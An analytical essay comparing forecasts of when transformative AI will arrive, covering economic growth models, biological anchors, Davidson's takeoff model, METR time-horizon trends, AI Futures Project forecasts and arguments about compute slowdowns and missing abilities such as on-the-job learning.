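The probability of transformative AI within twenty years varies by a factor of about forty across the rows, or by a factor of three without the calendar-year count, which is hard to defend. The ratio of this probability to the probability for the following fifty years stays between 0.40 and 0.55, because every row assumes a yearly chance that is constant or falls slowly.

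### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described the last two million years as three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output doubles at a steady interval within each mode. A faster mode begins as a tiny part of the economy and eventually dominates it. In the version he prefers, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Hunting accounted for about nine doublings of world output, and farming for between seven and eight.

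Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by assuming that industry would last for as many doublings as some earlier mode. The date depends on which earlier mode he chooses, how he counts the doublings and which version of the model he uses. For some dates, he treats the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode. He gives ten dates: 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2067, 2072, 2075, 2120 and 2162.

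Three of these dates have passed. Of the remaining seven, one is in the soon period, four are in the later period and two come after 2096. Weighting the seven equally gives probabilities of 14%, 57% and 29%, and a soon-to-later ratio of 0.25. A constant yearly chance would give a ratio of at least 0.4. The ratio here is lower because, in Hanson's scheme, the economy has to grow by a certain amount before the next mode can begin. The seven dates all come from the same few transitions, so they are not independent evidence, and they all depend on the assumption that a faster mode is possible.

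Hanson's summaries vary as much as the dates. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay dated 1 June 1998, he expected the transition in about 150 years. Four days later, in a message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that it might come within about 50 years. In the abstract of another version of the paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

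He tested the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. A version with four growth terms predicted that output would increase 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold increase. His preferred version predicted only a 22-fold increase and gave a date of about 2060 for the dominance of industry, compared with 2020 when fitted to the full data. He concluded that the method is worse at predicting timing than growth rates.

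The preferred version has also matched later growth poorly. It implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years when industry reaches dominance in 2020, but in Roodman's data the doubling up to 2019 took 19 years.

### Roodman's model of world output

*A note on historical economic growth*, an essay on Karnofsky's blog, points out that growth since the industrial revolution could be a separate mode or the latest part of one continuous acceleration. Roodman modelled continuous acceleration. In his equation, the increase in output over the next moment depends mainly on current output raised to some power, plus a random shock that later growth builds on. If the power is above one, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms.

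He explains the mechanism with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The next generation has four times as much to invest, which raises each input from two units to six and output ninefold, to 36. Each doubling of output takes less time than the one before, so if innovations spread without delay, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

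Roodman fitted the equation to data from 10,000 BC to 2019. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range describes uncertainty about the median, so the dates in individual simulated histories are more spread out. Taken literally, the model implies a probability of slightly under half for arrival within twenty years, almost all the rest for the following fifty years, and practically none for no arrival in that time.

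The world would change before output became infinite. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, and Roodman's fitted curve passes that rate about seven years before it reaches infinite output. By this test, transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive within twenty years.

Few people should accept that figure as it stands. In the model, the chance that growth never explodes is 1 in 10^69, which is absurd for any forecast about society. It is that small because the calculation ignores the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman himself calls the near-certainty of an explosion implausible. Someone who gave the equation a 20% chance of being right, and expected no transformation if it was wrong, would get about 10% for each period and 80% for no arrival in either.

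The fit to recent history is also poor. When Roodman used only the data before 1820, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated histories. The values for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th percentile of predictions from earlier data, while four values since 1990 were low. The nineteenth-century misses fit Hanson's model of separate growth modes better, and the recent ones suggest that the acceleration has stopped, at least for now. The fitted curve implies world economic growth of more than 8% a year in 2026, but growth has been a few percent a year.

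This kind of extrapolation has failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a similar curve, which became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, an exact day they seem to have chosen as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026) projects a peak of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people in the late 2060s or 2070s if current trends hold.

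For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. As people grew richer, they had fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. AI could restore this feedback loop by doing the work of people. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can substitute very effectively for labour, because capital then produces output that pays for more capital.

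This makes the forecast partly circular. The long record gives some reason to expect an explosion if a technology restores the loop, but it gives little evidence of when AI will be able to do so. When Roodman added natural resources to a version of the model without random shocks, growth used them up faster than they recovered, and output collapsed soon after taking off.

Steady recent growth is also evidence against transformative AI arriving very early. In the richest economies, output per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1900, and Open Philanthropy found no sign of acceleration. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, says this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. Steady growth is weaker evidence about the 2040s, because the economy may not speed up much until AI can replace most labour.

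### The burden of proof for this century

Some people reject all such forecasts because they make our time look too special. Karnofsky takes this objection seriously, partly because he once found it persuasive. He gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century, meaning that AI arrives and humans stop being the main force in events. In the stronger version, whatever replaces them can also build a stable civilisation across the galaxy.

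Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. On this view, raising that chance to 15% takes extraordinary evidence.

Karnofsky replies that the present is not a randomly chosen point in history. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, everyone alive today is among the earliest humans, and early centuries have more chance to shape what follows. For most of the past, populations were tiny and technology hardly improved. He thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that a stable galactic civilisation begins within the next hundred centuries, an average of 1 in 1,000 per century. That is still about a hundred times lower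 than the chance he defends.

He closes some of the remaining gap with facts about the present. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. Growth cannot continue at the current rate for more than about another 8,000 years, so periods like this one must be rare. Serious work on AI also began less than a century ago, and if AGI is fairly easy to build, it should arrive early in that work.

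The reply is persuasive against a prior of one in millions, but it does not show that 15–30% is right. For the three probabilities in question, the objection is weaker from the start, because only one century can be the most important, whereas any number can contain a transformation, and two transformations have already happened. A forecaster who starts from a rate per doubling of output, or from Davidson's formula, has already accounted for fast growth or the short history of AI research, and should not count them again as evidence for early arrival.

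## Forecasts from computing power and task length

Other forecasters start from how AI systems work and how capable they are, which base rates leave out. They estimate what AI would need to transform the world and project when AI will meet that requirement. For a long time they measured the requirement in computing power, but many now use the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

### Biological anchors

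In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI once computers could match it. He gave 2010 as the date for supercomputers, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned similarly and predicted 2029. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, says the method has a surprisingly good record compared with other predictions of the time, even though human-level AI did not arrive in 2010.

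In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, changed what the method measures. A computer fast enough to run a brain-sized program is useless until someone has trained the program, and training takes far more computation than running it. She therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. She did not know which biological comparison was the right one, so she weighted six of them:

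| Anchor | Computation needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain performs from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
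| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all our ancestors' nervous systems performed | 10% |

The anchors are very far apart. A brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, which comes to 10^24 operations over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The figure for evolution is about 10^41. The horizon matters so much because if a model has to act for a thousand times longer before it learns whether it did well, training it takes about a thousand times as much computation. The weights on the six anchors add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six are too low, so her curve cannot rise above 90%.

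She then projected how much computation the largest AI project could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two or three years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it hit 1% of American GDP. Together, these trends give 12 to 14 doublings a decade, a 5,000- to 16,000-fold increase. After the budget hits its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy, which leaves eight or nine doublings a decade. She also capped how far hardware and algorithms could eventually improve.

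If R is the unknown requirement and C(y) is what the largest project can afford in year y, counted in the same algorithms, the cumulative probability is

F(y) = probability that R ≤ C(y)

The curve rises quickly while spending grows and flattens afterwards. It passes 50% a little after 2050.

In 2022 Cotra revised her forecast to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. By then she thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that training on short tasks might be enough to produce it. Both changes shift weight towards the anchors that require less computing power.

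Several of the 2020 inputs are now out of date. Developers passed 10^24 operations in a single training run in about 2022, and the world did not change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the lifetime anchor, taken at face value, was too low. Cotra had expected this and had adjusted it upwards because artificial networks learn less efficiently than brains. Computation and algorithms have also improved faster than forecasters assumed in later models based on hers. The comparison with the brain is also much less useful now. In 2020 no AI system came close to doing a skilled person's work, so biology was one of the few places to look for an estimate of R. The AI Futures Project argues that forecasters can now learn more from what AI systems do as their training grows.

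### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's projection, algorithms improve at the same rate however capable AI becomes. Davidson, who devised the priors based on years of failed research, later built a model in which AI contributes to its own improvement.

He divided AI research and the wider economy into many tasks, then set one level of computation at which AI can do 20% of the tasks and another at which it can do all of them. In his model, when AI takes over some research tasks, it adds to human research labour. The extra labour produces better algorithms and chips, with the diminishing returns that economists assume for research in general, and these improvements let AI take over more tasks. Investment also rises once people notice what AI can do.

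Davidson ran the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges he found plausible (a Monte Carlo simulation). His median estimate of the computation needed for AGI with 2022 algorithms was 10^36 operations. Full automation of the economy came before 2100 in 89% of runs, with a median date of 2043. Going from 20% to 100% of tasks automated took a median of 2.9 years, but more than 12 years in 10% of runs.

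Counted from the end of 2026, with the elapsed years removed, these forecasts divide as follows:

| Forecast | Soon | Later | No arrival | Soon-to-later ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | 36% | 38% | 26% | 0.95 |
| Cotra's revision, 2022 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 1.9 |
| Davidson's takeoff model | 52% | 35% | 12% | 1.5 |

The last row does not add up to 100% because of rounding. Cotra's revision gave no estimates for years after 2050, so the second row assumes that her forecast for those years keeps the shape of her 2020 curve.

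Davidson's prior gives a probability of about 84% that AGI will not arrive in the next seventy years, whereas his takeoff model gives a 12% probability that full automation, a stricter test, will not arrive in that time. Most of the gap comes from the takeoff model's assumption that enough computation, with the right algorithms, will automate everything. A reader who gives that assumption a 70% chance of being right, and expects no arrival otherwise, would get 37% for the next twenty years, 25% for the fifty years after that and 39% for no arrival in either period. The ratio of the first probability to the second would stay at 1.5.

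According to the AI Futures Project, the takeoff model gives earlier medians, in the late 2020s or early 2030s, when it uses current data on computation and algorithms. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median inputs. Neither figure comes with probabilities for much later dates, so they can't be used to work out the probability of each of the three outcomes.

### METR's time horizons

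METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures them against the time people take to do the same work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person t hours. The curve has the form

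p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures difficulty. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original task set. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

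From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or growth of 3.3 times a year. Using data since 2024, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days in its Time Horizon 1.1 release, which is growth of about 17 times a year. Forecasters who use the data tend to assume slower growth. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo used a doubling time of four months and Eli Lifland used four and a half. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that by early March, the horizon she had forecast in mid-January for the whole of 2026 already looked clearly too low.

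The measured horizon depends on the task set. When the new release raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, GPT-5's horizon rose to more than three and a half hours. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting error that had modestly inflated some recent values. A correction that cut the horizon by 20% would remove only a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the recent pace.

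The lack of long tasks matters more, because it makes the trend hardest to measure in the range where forecasters most want to know whether it continues. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon well only if the set includes enough tasks that the model fails. When the model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and a few results can change the estimate substantially. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the expanded set as nearly saturated.

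### From sixteen hours to a working year

Suppose the best horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or almost seven doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, the horizon would reach a working year around the end of 2027. If each takes seven months, it would get there in spring 2030.

Neither date is a forecast of transformative AI, because a 50% chance of success is too low for most uses, particularly when nobody can easily check a year's work. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more short tasks, but the formula gives a rough estimate. If, for illustration, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, then β is about 0.86 and the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% chance of completing a year-long task would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of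 about ten hours. Its horizon would have to double nearly eight more times for it to reach 99% on the year-long task.

Software is also a favourable field for AI. METR found similar exponential trends elsewhere but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field in which they are a thousand times shorter needs ten more doublings. Adding these requirements to the original extrapolation gives:

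| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on year-long software tasks | 7 | End of 2027 | Spring 2030 |
| 99% success on the same tasks | 15 | Autumn 2029 | Autumn 2034 |
| 99% success in a field with horizons a thousand times shorter | 25 | Early 2032 | Summer 2040 |

All these dates fall within the next twenty years. The last target would slip past 2046 only if the doubling time lengthened to an average of more than ten months. On this measure, then, unreliability and uneven abilities delay transformative AI, but not by enough on their own to move it past 2046. A forecaster who expects it later than that has to believe either that the trend will slow or that the measure misses something important.

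The AI Futures Project suggests as a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted already. The data on task length begin in 2019, so the rule supports extrapolating to about 2033, well short of 2040. Computing power may also stop growing at its present rate before then.

The measure may not capture how messy real work is. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and aims that can't be scored this way. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. A person doing one of METR's tasks also has no background in the project, like a new hire or a contractor, so someone who knows the code could often finish an eight-hour task in less time.

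Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is large and growing. He cites data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, which show much shorter horizons than METR's chart does. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is probably the most important evidence against the early dates, because it concerns the kind of work that AI would have to take over. However, it covers only a few months, and Anthropic has not released data of the same quality.

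How much this changes the calculation depends on how slow the growth is. If the horizon on real research work were one hour in December 2026, it would need eleven doublings to reach a working year. That would take until spring 2033 if each doubling took seven months, and until late 2037 if each took a year. The date would fall after 2046 only if each doubling took nearly two years or longer.

### The AI Futures Project's model

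Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. In their model, AI first automates coding at an AI company, then learns to choose and interpret experiments, a skill they call research taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

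The original version extended METR's trend to whatever horizon an automated coder might need, with three corrections. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would make the horizon grow more slowly, while AI that speeds up research would make it grow faster. The horizon may also grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total.

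METR's own tests did not support the faster-than-exponential curve. On models released between 2019 and March 2025, a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a METR note, presents a rival to the AI Futures model. Its main objection to that model is that the setting for faster-than-exponential growth can alone move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, which is from early in the first twenty years to the start of the following fifty. METR thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine this setting.

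The forecasters have largely accepted this criticism. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave most weight to another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. If u is the uplift, the simple version assumes that u − 1 doubles at a fixed interval d. The time until it reaches the level of an automated coder, U, is then

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

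Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching the target takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Present uplift is the most uncertain input. A value of 1.04, which he treats as something like a lower bound, moves the date to spring 2030, and the 4 that Anthropic's employees reported in a survey moves it to autumn 2027. These differences are much smaller than the one between 2028 and 2049, which is the main reason to prefer this measure. However, nobody has yet measured uplift nearly as carefully as METR measures horizons.

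The group also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the dates are right, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The methods also share a projection of how fast computing power and algorithms will improve, so an error there would move all three dates together.

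Their forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Between April and December 2025, the model's date for a slightly stronger milestone slipped by up to five years, mostly because the forecasters corrected the model. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can replace programmers, partly because the old version contained a bug. In April 2026, new data reversed some of the change. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the group said its dates were slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

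An automated coder would transform one occupation at a few companies. The AI Futures Project's closest milestone to AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for this expert-level AI as December 2030 and Lifland's as January 2035, about one and three years after their medians for the automated coder at the time. In April, the medians for both milestones moved earlier by similar amounts. A reader's comment to the AI Futures Project quoted Kokotajlo's August forecast page and gave Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI as November 2028. Rodriguez and Cox report that he expects AI research to be fully automated by the end of 2028.

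Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier again in November 2026, after METR published a report based on work inside Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a new update from the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI able to automate all AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the project does. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz agrees with the shift toward earlier dates but thinks some people are overreacting. He thinks they should have changed their forecasts months earlier, based on evidence AI companies had already given, and that they now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case when it is only a serious possibility.

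### How much AI speeds up AI research

The short gap between an automated coder and AI that matches experts depends on AI accelerating research. Estimates of the current speed-up vary a good deal. A METR study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR considers that too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. In Anthropic's internal surveys, the speed-up employees said they had noticed rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. The two surveys are not quite comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole.

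Research also speeds up less than coding does. If coding takes up a share s of the work and becomes u times as fast, research becomes 1 / (1 − s + s/u) times as fast. If coding is half the work and becomes 4 times as fast, research becomes 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them.

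For progress to sustain itself, each doubling of research speed has to take less time than the last. Let b be the ratio of one doubling time to the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and b is 0.7, roughly the value in the *AI 2027* model, an unlimited number of doublings fit into 3.3 years. If b is 1.2, ten doublings take 26 years. In the later AI Futures Project model, the median b is 1.2 when only research taste improves and computing power stays fixed, and b is below 1 in 38% of simulations.

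So on the forecasters' central estimate, feedback from research taste alone would fade out, and a fast transition would also require growing computing power and better coding. The measured speed-ups are little use for estimating b, because they show how much AI helps today, while b depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how quickly AI gets better at finding them. Lifland nevertheless put the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an automated coder at 60%, above the model's 43%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds hardware.

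### How much probability is left after 2046

Lifland gives late arrival a good deal of probability. In December 2025 he put a 10% chance on an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. These points are so far apart that the probabilities between them depend on how one joins them. A straight line gives 61% by the end of 2046, and a line on a logarithmic scale of years gives 71%. Counted from the end of 2026, the soon period gets between 58% and 69%, and no arrival gets at most 11%. His median has since moved about two years earlier, so the soon period's share should now be somewhat higher.

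In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave late arrival a much lower probability, with a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Halstead's figures leave a 20% chance that an automated coder arrives after January 2035, but they do not show how much of that chance falls after 2046.

Much of this remaining probability comes from the forecasters' distrust of their own model. With Lifland's inputs, the model reached 90% in 2062, and he moved that date to 2085. Halstead's version gave nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut that to 80% because the model's forecast seemed too confident, roughly doubling the chance of a longer wait. Kokotajlo also widened his range, in both directions. The model was built to describe the next few years and is of little use for the 2060s. The forecasters acknowledge that the further ahead they run it, the more likely events are to depart from it dramatically.

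The forecasts probably also make little allowance for a pause or strict regulation. The group's earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some forecasters were already assuming there would be none, and all of them have assumed this since August 2026.

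## Reasons arrival may take more than twenty years

Forecasts based on computing power and task length put most of the probability before 2047. They assume that companies will keep adding computing power at roughly the present rate, and that more of it will give AI the abilities it still lacks. Doubting these assumptions, or expecting wars, regulation or pauses to slow the work, is a reason to move some probability from the next twenty years to the following fifty, and some to no arrival in either period.

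### Limits to growth in computing power

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the machines used to train the largest models were on course to become about 160 times as powerful between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times a year. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.4 times a year, and most of the remaining growth came from higher spending. The essay puts the cost of a leading training system at $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace, one would cost $140 billion in 2028, $770 billion in 2030, and more than the world's current annual output around 2036.

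Investors will not keep increasing their spending on computing power unless AI has already transformed the economy. If it hasn't, spending will level off and computing power will grow only as fast as chips improve, which is 1.4 times a year. The essay projects a 2,000-fold increase in computing power between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

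If arrival depends on growth in computing power, the yearly chance should be highest in the next few years and then fall. Suppose it is 6% from 2027 to 2031 and 1.5% after that. The chance of no transformative AI in the first five years is 0.94^5, or 73.4%. Over the full twenty years it is 0.734 × 0.985^15, or 58.5%, so the chance of arrival within twenty years is 41.5%. After fifty more years at 1.5%, the chance that it still hasn't arrived is 0.585 × 0.985^50, or 27.5%, so the chance that it arrives during those fifty years is 31%.

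| Yearly chance | Soon | Later | No arrival | Soon-to-later ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% throughout | 71% | 28% | 1% | 2.6 |
| 6% for ten years, then 1.5% | 54% | 25% | 22% | 2.2 |
| 6% for five years, then 1.5% | 41% | 31% | 27% | 1.3 |
| 1.5% throughout | 26% | 39% | 35% | 0.67 |

(Some rows miss 100% because of rounding.)

If the yearly chance of arrival falls from 6% to 1.5% after five years, the probability of arrival within twenty years is about 30 points lower than if it stays at 6%. The probability of arrival in the following fifty years rises by only about 3 points. The rest of the difference is added to the probability of no arrival in either period, because many decades can pass without success at 1.5% a year. This forecast also goes out of date quickly. Someone who still believes it at the end of 2031, when transformative AI has not arrived, should put the probability of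 arrival in the next twenty years at only 26%.

The date of the drop therefore matters a lot, and current evidence puts it around 2030 or somewhat later. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) concluded that investment, chips, data and energy could all stay on trend until 2030. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the top AI companies can outgrow the rest of the industry for a few more years, because other firms still have most of the world's AI computing power. After that, the top companies' growth will depend on total production. AI investment is already near $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks speeding up production from there would require dramatic economic changes. If investment multiplied by 2.35 each year, it would reach $30 trillion in four years.

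The supply of computing power for AI shows some early signs of strain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists findings from May 2026 that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and that memory has risen to nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, another forum post, forecasts that the largest training systems will draw 2 gigawatts in 2028 instead of 5, and will reach 5 between 2029 and 2031.

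Growth in AI investment has slowed only slightly, from 85% in 2024 to an estimated 76% in 2026, according to the investment commentary Advisor Perspectives (2026). The commentary expects growth to keep falling to 2030. But AI companies tend to underestimate what they will spend, and they raised their spending plans by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026.

Growth after the drop may also be faster than 1.4 times a year. One reader of the LessWrong essay expects 1.56 times a year, because factories will make more chips each year as well as better ones. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22.

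### How much less computing would slow AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what a slowdown in computing would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on the computation used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also take computation, so algorithms soon settle into improving at a rate proportional to the growth in computing power. Both influences on the horizon then move together:

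growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant. If growth in computing power halves, so does growth in the horizon.

The paper tests part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in how much computation was used to train them. The horizon rose with computation roughly as predicted over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. The paper describes this evidence as limited. It then uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown delays the projected date of a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% success, and by seven years at 80% success.

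The rule gives much later dates for demanding work when applied to METR's trend. The table uses the hardest target from the earlier extrapolation, which is 99% success on year-long tasks in a field far less favourable than software. It assumes that computing power grows by a factor of 3.55 a year until 2030 and 1.4 a year after that, so each doubling of task length then takes about 3.7 times as long.

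| Doubling time until 2030 | Date if the trend continues | Date if computing slows in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2032 | Early 2038 |
| Four months | Spring 2034 | Spring 2046 |
| Seven months | Summer 2040 | About 2069 |

This is probably the best argument for giving the later period a substantial share of the probability, because it requires only a slowdown in spending, not an unknown barrier. That slowdown has to come eventually unless AI transforms the economy first.

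The rule depends on computation being the only limit on research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a runaway improvement in software. If AI researchers can find better algorithms without many more experiments, progress could stay fast after computing slows. Progress would also continue for a while because companies need time to learn to use the machines they have. A commenter on the LessWrong essay estimates that if computing slows greatly by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Starting the slowdown in 2032 moves the date in the table's middle row from 2046 to late 2040.

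Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027, before spending has to level off. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a language model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computation. At that rate, ten times as much computation removes only about 11% of the error. Companies have found other ways to improve models, such as rewarding them for correct answers to problems that a program can check. Ord thinks this kind of training can grow by perhaps another hundredfold before it becomes as expensive to expand as the rest of training.

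One reply is that even if spending stopped growing, better algorithms and chips would still multiply effective computation by about ten every 1.6 years. That assumes algorithms keep improving at the present rate, which they don't in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Small reductions in error have also accompanied large gains in ability before. Ord's prediction covers 2027 onwards, so nobody can check it yet.

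Ord still thinks early arrival is more likely than not. His Forethought essay gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Depending on how one interpolates between these points, this implies a 54–60% chance of arrival within twenty years, about 23% in the fifty years after that, and 17–24% for no arrival in either period.

### Abilities that AI may still lack

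One reason AGI might come late, according to Scott Alexander in *My AI Opinions*, is that a language model's notes may turn out to be a poor substitute for memory. The model starts each task with what it learned in training, plus any notes it can read, whereas a new employee learns how a company works over several months and becomes much more useful.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. In an interview that Patel published as *AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also stresses that AI does not yet learn this way. In a 2026 article on the French site Alliancy, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks AI has to learn how the physical world behaves, as animals do, and that predicting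 text does not teach this.

Patel's and Karpathy's dates both fall well within the next twenty years. Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work, 2045, falls just within them. All three think something is missing and that researchers will probably find it in time.

For a missing ability such as learning on the job to delay arrival past 2046, finding it must also take decades. If researchers have an even chance of finding it within ten years, and the yearly chance is constant, they have a 75% chance within twenty. If they have been trying and failing to find it since 1956, Laplace's rule gives them a 22% chance within twenty. So the argument depends on whether researchers have long tried and failed to solve learning on the job, or whether few worked on it until models became good enough for it to matter.

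Results from 2025 and 2026 favour the second view. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. The difference between the two scores suggests such workarounds can make up for a good deal of missing memory, at least over the length of a game. A job lasts far longer, and nobody has a comparable test for months of accumulated experience.

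AI improved as quickly at mathematics. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a research-level test, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

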